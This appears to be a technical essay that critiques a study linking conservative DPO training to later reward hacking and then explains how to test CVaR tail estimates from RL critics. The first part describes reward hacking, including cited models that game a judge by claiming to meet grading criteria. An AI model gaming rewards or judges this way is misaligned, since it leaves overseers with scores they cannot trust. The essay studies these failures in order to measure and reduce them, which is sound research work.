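Three scores can fall in six orders, so a perfect increase arises by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues report a probability below 0.05, which three points can't support. They also don't report the spread over repeated runs, although they recommend at least three random seeds for future tests. Their proposed safe limit for β, about 1.08, comes from a curve with three adjustable parameters fitted to the same three points. Such a curve can fit the points exactly whether or not the pattern is real.

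The design also can't show whether the damage comes from the first stage, from a heavier penalty in the second, or from both. The second stage, online training, penalizes drift from the starting checkpoint, and the penalty's weight is β divided by a measure of the current drift. For the same drift, the most conservative version therefore had a penalty 7.7 times as heavy as the least conservative one.

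Other experiments show that the online penalty matters by itself. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced reward hacking. A penalty weight of 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten seeds. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that gradually weakening the penalty worked better than holding it fixed, and that periodically resetting the model from which the penalty measures drift worked better still.

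The damage score also has a problem. The gap was mostly negative, and it was most volatile in the least conservative run, where it swung to about −3 million. Sahoo and colleagues take the negative gap as a sign that the learned reward overestimates true performance, but by their formula it means that the learned reward did worse than accuracy, each measured against its starting value.

A swing of that size suggests that measured accuracy started at zero. If ε is the usual rounding constant for 32-bit numbers, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, a rise in accuracy from zero to 36% produces a gap of about −3 million. The damage score counts this improvement as zero. A run that starts with zero accuracy and a positive learned reward also has a gap of 1 at the first step, before any hacking. Damage scores are therefore not comparable between runs with different starting points, and the least conservative run may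 have scored low because of its starting point.

### The proposed mechanism

Sahoo and colleagues explain their result by arguing that conservative training makes the language model's answers less varied. They say these narrower answers lie outside the reward models' training data, so the reward models disagree more, which gives the language model errors to exploit.

Their measurements barely support the first step. Entropy, which measures how varied the model's word choices are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions. During online training, it rose slightly in the most conservative version and fell slightly in the least conservative one.

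The accompanying proof doesn't support it either. The proposition states that entropy never increases with β, but the derivative in the appendix is positive or zero, which means entropy never decreases. A two-answer example shows why the proposition can't hold in general. Suppose the original model gives each answer half the time, and one answer has an implicit reward one point higher. The ideal DPO policy then gives the better answer 96% of the time with β = 0.310 and 60% with β = 2.379, so the more conservative policy is more varied. If the original model instead gives the worse answer 90% of the time, the less conservative policy is more varied. It gives the better answer 74% of the time, while the more conservative policy gives the worse answer 86% of the time.

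The second step conflicts with the paper's data. The most conservative version's answers were closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative version's (an average distance of 0.163 versus 0.175). Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis but still conclude that conservatism pushes answers away from the data.

Disagreement among the reward models rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. But most of that rise came between the first two versions, while most of the rise in damage came between the last two. Disagreement may contribute to the damage, but it doesn't track it closely.

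### Related evidence from language models

No independent replication of the experiment appears to have been published. The closest large study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), covers only the first stage. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods with seven values of β. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from the original, so too little conservatism was harmful. Too much may also be harmful, because under tight limits on drift the models' implicit rewards depended more strongly on answer length, a crude sign of quality that later training might exploit.

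The starting checkpoint can affect later reward hacking. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of preparing models before training them to satisfy written grading criteria. One group learned from a fixed set of answers by a stronger model. The other wrote its own answers and learned to match the stronger model's word probabilities at each point. After reinforcement learning on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first group's answers and 1.7% of the second's for language such as claiming to meet the criteria. When the judge was told to ignore such claims, the first group's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

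In a related test on health questions, the first kind of preparation also gave lower entropy, as Sahoo and colleagues' explanation requires. But the two preparations differ in much more than entropy, and neither varies the strength of a conservative penalty. Wang and colleagues say that entropy alone doesn't explain why one group gained more from reinforcement learning.

A different starting point doesn't always change the outcome. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models from two different checkpoints against a flawed automatic checker. Correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2% for one and from 31.2% to 0.5% for the other, while the checker accepted almost every answer. The checkpoints had been trained on different mixtures of examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conservatism.

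### An experiment that would settle the question

Sahoo and colleagues' result is only weak evidence that conservative preference training makes later hacking worse, but it is a reason to test whether it does. A better experiment would use at least six values of β, spread over two orders of magnitude, with five seeds for each. All of these runs would have the same online penalty weight, and a second set with a different weight would show whether the result depends on that choice. Because each run measures drift from its own checkpoint, the researchers should also repeat some runs with the original model as a common reference.

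Accuracy and learned reward should be reported separately, without dividing either by a starting value that may be close to zero. The most informative comparison would be accuracy at the same learned reward. If the models began with similar accuracy and more conservative starting points consistently gave lower accuracy in that comparison, the claim would have solid support.

Testing for a reversal would also require a model trained with little or no conservatism. Each answer's true quality would have to be measured on a graded scale, because right-or-wrong scores are too coarse.

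## How can one test whether a tail estimate is good enough to act on?

A tail estimate is good enough to act on if the policy it selects has a better true tail than the policy selected by the estimated average. A developer can test this in five steps: compare two separately trained critics, check the predicted quantiles against new returns, measure the chosen policy's tail on new runs, do the same for a risk-neutral policy, and try the critic on cases known to be bad. The early steps take few resources but can miss errors that the critics share. Only the third and fourth steps together directly test whether the chosen policy has a worse tail than the risk-neutral one, and at strict risk levels they can take thousands of runs.

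### Comparing two critics

The developer can split the data in half, train one critic on each half, and have both estimate the CVaR of every candidate policy. If the critics' errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between the two sets of estimates equals r_T², the fraction of the estimates' variation that reflects true differences. In the ten-option example, the correlation would be about 0.2.

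The same two critics can show whether the mean is the better guide to the tail. Write M₁ for one critic's estimated means, and T₁ and T₂ for the two critics' tail estimates. The correlation between M₁ and T₂ is then ρ · r_M · r_T, so the condition for a reversal, ρ · r_M > r_T, becomes

corr(M₁, T₂) > corr(T₁, T₂).

In the example, the two sides are 0.28 and 0.20, so the developer can expect the mean-based choice to have the better tail. Estimating either correlation precisely takes many candidate policies. With ten policies, a measured correlation of 0.2 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.7, and with a hundred the interval still runs from about 0.0 to 0.4.

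Error that the critics share raises their agreement without making them more accurate. Suppose the true tails have a standard deviation of 1, the shared error 1.9 and each critic's own error 0.6, all independent. The two critics' estimates then correlate at 0.93, although r_T², the squared correlation between a critic's estimates and the true tails, is only 0.2. Low agreement is therefore a clear warning that the estimates are poor, but critics that agree closely may still be wrong about the tails.

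*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) audited 33 agents with distributional critics on three miniature Atari games. It looked for decisions where the critic predicted a trade-off in risk, meaning that neither of the two top-rated actions was better at every quantile. It then restarted the game from that point 2,000 times for each action to measure the true returns. Among agents with a quantile critic, those trained on the same game with different random seeds reproduced a median of only 3.8% of the size of a critic's largest predicted trade-offs. Depending on the game and the type of critic, the restarts refuted 40 to 95% of these predictions.

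Averaging five critics to reduce such noise helped only partly. The share of refuted predictions fell from 95% to 57% in one game, from 95% to 81% in another, and from 100% to 98% in the third.

### Checking the predicted quantiles

About 5% of new returns should fall below the predicted 5% quantile. In 1,000 independent runs, that is about 50 returns, and chance alone rarely takes the count outside 37 to 63. A count of 80 would show that the critic is too optimistic.

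Predictions from the same run share an outcome, so the developer should keep each run's data together. *SentryVLA* (2026), which describes a method for controlling robots, did this when checking a predicted 95% quantile. It reports that 94.4% of held-out cases fell below the quantile, and that a correction fitted on separate runs raised this to 95.0%.

A tail estimate can be accurate on average but wrong for the actions the policy prefers. If 4% of returns fall below the predicted 5% quantile for nine actions in ten, and 14% do for the tenth, the overall rate is still 5%. The policy may well prefer the tenth action because its estimated tail is better than its real one. The developer therefore has to repeat the count for just the actions the policy prefers.

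A critic can also pass a test without being useful. If it predicts the same distribution for every action, its overall coverage can be perfect, but it can't rank the actions. Prasad tried to repair the critics by rescaling their predictions. On the Atari games, the only rescaling that reduced the refutations shrank the largest predicted trade-offs to 12–22% of their original size, and the rescaled critics identified no real trade-offs.

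Coverage also ignores how bad the worst runs are. A widely used test described in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) takes the runs below the predicted quantile and checks whether their average return matches the predicted CVaR. *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (Moldenhauer and Pitera, 2017) proposes a test that needs no predicted quantile. It subtracts the predicted CVaR from every return, adds up the results starting from the worst, and counts how many runs it can include before the total stops being negative.

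In the ten runs of the short route, the two worst returns are −34 and −18, and the next two are both 9. The test subtracts the critic's predicted CVaR at 20% from each return and adds up the differences, starting with the worst run. If the critic predicts −10, the running total is −24, −32, −13 and then +6. The total is still negative after three of the ten runs, which is more than 20%, so the prediction was too optimistic. With the correct prediction of −26, the total reaches zero after two runs, or 20%.

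These tests use a fixed number of runs. A developer who watches the results arrive and stops at the first bad sign will raise too many false alarms. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, build on a test that avoids this by treating each run as a bet against the critic. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

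1 − λ + λ · max(q − R, 0) / (α · (q − C)),

where R is the return, q and C are the predicted quantile and CVaR, and λ is the stake. If both predictions are correct, the factor averages 1, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. For the short route, with a stake of 0.1, a return of −34 multiplies the capital by 1.9 and any return of −18 or more multiplies it by 0.9. The test can give false alarms if q is wrong, even when C is right. Wang and Yu's own version therefore uses the lowest capital over all plausible quantiles, at some cost in sensitivity.

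### Measuring the chosen policy and a risk-neutral one

Testing the tail estimate for the chosen policy requires new runs, because the optimizer's curse affects any data used to choose that policy. This includes tuning data, and also the new runs if the developer uses them to pick among several policies.

Tests that restart a simulator can also mislead. In Prasad's first attempt, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart played out identically and all the predicted risk looked false. A second attempt used only 200 restarts and a fixed threshold. It "confirmed" two-thirds of the predictions, but these results were all noise, because two samples from the same distribution always differ a little. The final audit compared each difference with the difference between two halves of a single action's restarts.

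A developer can tell whether the tail estimate helped only by comparing the true tail of the chosen policy with that of the policy the same critic would choose by its estimated average. Prasad made this comparison for single decisions, using CVaR at 10%. The table gives the share of decisions in which each rule picked the action with the better true CVaR, and the average CVaR lost through wrong picks.

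| Critic and game | Choice by CVaR: correct | Choice by mean: correct | Choice by CVaR: loss | Choice by mean: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile critic, Breakout | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| Quantile critic, Seaquest | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Quantile critic, Asterix | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| C51, Breakout | 65% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C51, Seaquest | 28% | 56% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C51, Asterix | 36% | 57% | 0.48 | 0.24 |

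In four of the six rows, choosing by the estimated tail gave a worse true tail. The cause of these reversals is unusually clear because both rules used the same critic and the agent played on in the same way afterwards. But each row covers only 14 to 35 decisions, all from cases where the critic predicted the largest trade-offs and the true CVaRs clearly differed. The table doesn't show that an agent following the CVaR rule throughout a game would have a worse tail. Prasad found no way to tell from the critic alone which games would go well.

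### A worked example with 1,000 runs

Suppose a developer runs a cautious policy and a risk-neutral one 1,000 times each and wants to compare their CVaRs at 1%. Only ten runs of each policy count. In this invented example, they return:

- cautious: −212, −148, −121, −97, −84, −73, −66, −58, −53, −48
- risk-neutral: −305, −214, −166, −135, −112, −95, −84, −71, −62, −56

The estimated CVaRs are the averages, −96 and −130. For the cautious policy, the variance within the tail is 2,396 and the quantile lies 48 points above the CVaR. The large-sample variance formula gives a standard error of

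√((2,396 + 0.99 × 48²) / 10) = 22 points,

and the same calculation for the risk-neutral policy gives 33. The approximate 95% intervals are −138 to −54 and −195 to −65, so they overlap widely.

The table adds two possible safety limits and a reckless policy with a CVaR of −310 (standard error 60). It also compares the average returns, assuming they differ by 4 points and individual returns have a standard deviation of 30.

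| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: risk-neutral minus cautious | 4 | 1.4 to 6.6 | Yes |
| CVaR: cautious minus risk-neutral | 34 | −44 to 112 | No |
| CVaR: cautious minus reckless | 214 | 89 to 339 | Yes |
| CVaR: cautious minus a limit of −150 | 54 | 12 to 96 | Yes |
| CVaR: cautious minus a limit of −120 | 24 | −18 to 66 | No |

The developer knows that caution lowers reward but not whether it improves the tail. If the true difference is 34 points, the developer needs about 10,700 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

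Even these intervals are too narrow. They are calculated as if the error were normally distributed, but ten runs are too few to justify this, and the real error is skewed. They also leave out disasters that never occurred in the test. If one run in a thousand returns −1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs contain none. Such disasters would lower the cautious policy's CVaR from −96 to about −191.

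Intervals that make no assumption about the shape of the tail are much wider. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, explain a standard one as moving a fraction ε of the probability to the worst possible outcome, where

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

and δ is the accepted chance of error. For 1,000 runs and δ = 5%, ε is 3.9%. This is more than the 1% that the CVaR averages over, so the lower limit is simply the worst possible return. The limit carries no information until there are about 15,000 runs.

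If no worst possible return is known, more runs alone don't make a tail estimate reliable. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja, 2020) shows that a method guaranteed to identify the option with the best CVaR, with a fixed level of confidence, needs infinitely many samples on average unless there is a limit on how heavy the tails can be. A sufficiently extreme loss changes the CVaR even when it is so rare that it almost never appears in the data.

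### Cases with a known answer

New runs reveal a shared error only if they reach the situations it affects, but the developer can create those situations deliberately. In the maze, the developer could place the guard on the short route in every run and check whether each critic lowers its estimate.

Tail estimates can also be checked in some situations in ordinary games where the correct answer is known. In a fifth of the Breakout positions with the largest predicted trade-offs, the ball was already lost and every continuation gave the same return, but the critics still predicted different risks for the two actions.

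Prasad also built a corridor in which the agent chooses at each step between a fixed reward and a gamble with the same average. The audit confirmed a trade-off at 143 of the 147 positions it examined, and the other four had none. The critic's CVaR picked the safer action at least 99% of the time. This shows that the test doesn't reject every critic and that the same type of critic can learn plainly visible risks. A critic that passes such tests may still misjudge a danger they leave out.

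### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary testing is slow when failures are rare. By a rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a failure rate of one in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million runs.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a network to predict from the starting conditions whether an agent would fail. The final agents failed too rarely to learn from, so the network learned from earlier, weaker versions. Testing agents from the starting conditions it rated most dangerous took 198 times fewer runs to find a failure in a driving simulator and 3,100 times fewer with a simulated humanoid.

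A tester who chooses difficult starts more often than they really occur has to correct for this when estimating the failure rate. Suppose 1% of real starts are difficult, but half of 1,000 test runs use them. Each difficult run then counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a run, and each easy one as 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. If 50 of the difficult runs fail and none of the easy ones do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%. In the driving simulator, this approach needed 750 runs to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% reliability, while ordinary testing needed 11,000.

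The targeted method also helped with choosing between policies. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in ordinary testing, so ordinary testing could not rank them. The targeted method found a policy at least three times as reliable as the one ordinary testing would select.

The estimate is right on average, but it is usually too low if the network misses a type of failure. In the example, suppose one easy start in 1,000 also fails. The true failure rate is then about 0.2%, but there is a 61% chance that the 500 easy runs contain no failure, which would give an estimate of 0.1%.

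A similar problem arises when the definition of failure changes. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for estimating how often a small language model writes toxic stories. Two methods steered the model towards stories that met the original definition. When the researchers widened the definition and reused the same samples, both methods underestimated the new rate by about 60%. The researchers' own method samples from the unmodified model but copies promising unfinished stories and splits each story's weight among its copies. Three of its four versions stayed within about 2% of the correct rate. In another test, its best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and a version guided by the toxicity score alone was less efficient.

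Extrapolating from milder losses can also save runs. Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, study how to divide a fixed number of runs among several options to find the one with the least tail risk. Comparing estimated CVaRs works poorly at extreme levels, so they estimate how heavy each tail is and extend it from a milder level:

extreme quantile ≈ mild quantile · (mild probability / extreme probability)^β,

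where β is the inverse of the tail index. If one loss in ten exceeds 50 points and β is 0.4, one in a thousand should exceed 50 × 100^0.4 = 315 points. The method updates these estimates as results arrive and moves runs to the options that are hardest to tell apart. It chose the right option more often than existing methods in simulations with ten heavy-tailed options.

The saving depends on the shape of the tail. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.4, the predicted loss is 500 points instead of 315. Ahn and Kim say their approach doesn't work for light tails, and it may do worse than ordinary comparisons at mild risk levels.

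### When outcomes are missing

All these tests assume the developer sees how every run ends. But often a person takes over, or a system rejects a case, and nobody learns what would have happened. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, calculates which CVaR values are consistent with a dataset that records outcomes only for selected cases.

In a loan version of one of the paper's examples, a lender knows the outcomes of a quarter of its loans, and half of those defaulted. One rule predicts that no loan defaults, and another predicts that every loan does. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and CVaR is the average loss in the worst half of cases. The rules look equally risky on the known loans. If none of the other loans defaulted, the CVaR over all loans is 0.25 for the first rule and 1 for the second. If all of the others defaulted, these values are reversed, so more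 data of the same kind can't show which rule is safer.

The range narrows if the developer can put a limit on how much hidden cases differ from visible ones. Mansouri uses a number Γ, the largest factor by which the odds of the outcome may differ between the two groups. With Γ = 2, between a third and two-thirds of the hidden loans defaulted, and the CVaR of either rule lies between 0.75 and 1, so the comparison is still undecided. Γ can't be estimated from the data and has to come from outside knowledge.

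In simulations, increasing the number of records from 1,000 to 100,000 reduced the average width of the interval from 0.61 to 0.15. Missing outcomes accounted for 0.09 of the width, and that part didn't shrink.

Mansouri also compared three prediction models on 20 datasets, each made by hiding more than half of a set of known loan outcomes. With the correct Γ of 3, the estimated ranges at the 5% level settled 37 of the 60 comparisons, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. Treating hidden loans like visible ones settled every comparison, but 16 of the 120 results across two risk levels were wrong.

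Recovering some of the hidden outcomes helps most when the developer chooses ones that are uncertain and would change the size of a large loss. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity at a fixed loss threshold, compared with 16% for a random selection.

These limits cover only outcomes that exist but are missing from the records. Estimating what a car would have done if its driver had not taken over requires a simulator or further assumptions about cause and effect.

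### Acting on the results

If the critics pass the early checks but the measured tails are too uncertain to compare, the natural choice is to collect more tail data. In the worked example, that means running each policy 10,700 times, which gives about 107 runs from its worst 1%. This takes computing time in a simulator, but on the road it means real accidents.

A milder risk level needs less data but gives less protection against rare disasters. Moving from 1% to 5% raises the number of tail runs in the example from 10 to 50, but a disaster that happens once in a thousand runs then makes up only a fiftieth of the tail instead of a tenth.

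When two critics agree well about averages but poorly about tails, the developer can use a weighted combination of the average and tail estimates. This protects less than the tail estimate alone against candidates with a good average but a bad tail, and setting the weights accurately takes many candidates.

If coverage is good for the recorded actions but bad for the ones the policy prefers, that is a reason to restrict the policy to actions that are common in the data. However, this also rules out good actions that are rare in the data, and it doesn't help if the common actions are themselves dangerous.

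If the critics fail on cases known to be bad, more agreement between them means little, and the policy should hand such cases to a person or a simple fallback. A fallback can have a well-understood tail and still do poorly on average. In Mansouri's loan data, always predicting a 50% chance of default gives a loss of 0.25 in every case, so its CVaR and average loss are both 0.25. The trained models have a much higher CVaR, about 0.85, but the fallback's average loss is almost twice theirs. Handing cases to a person takes time and attention, and it improves the tail only if the person handles them better than the policy would. It also prevents us from seeing how the policy would have done, which makes the next test harder.
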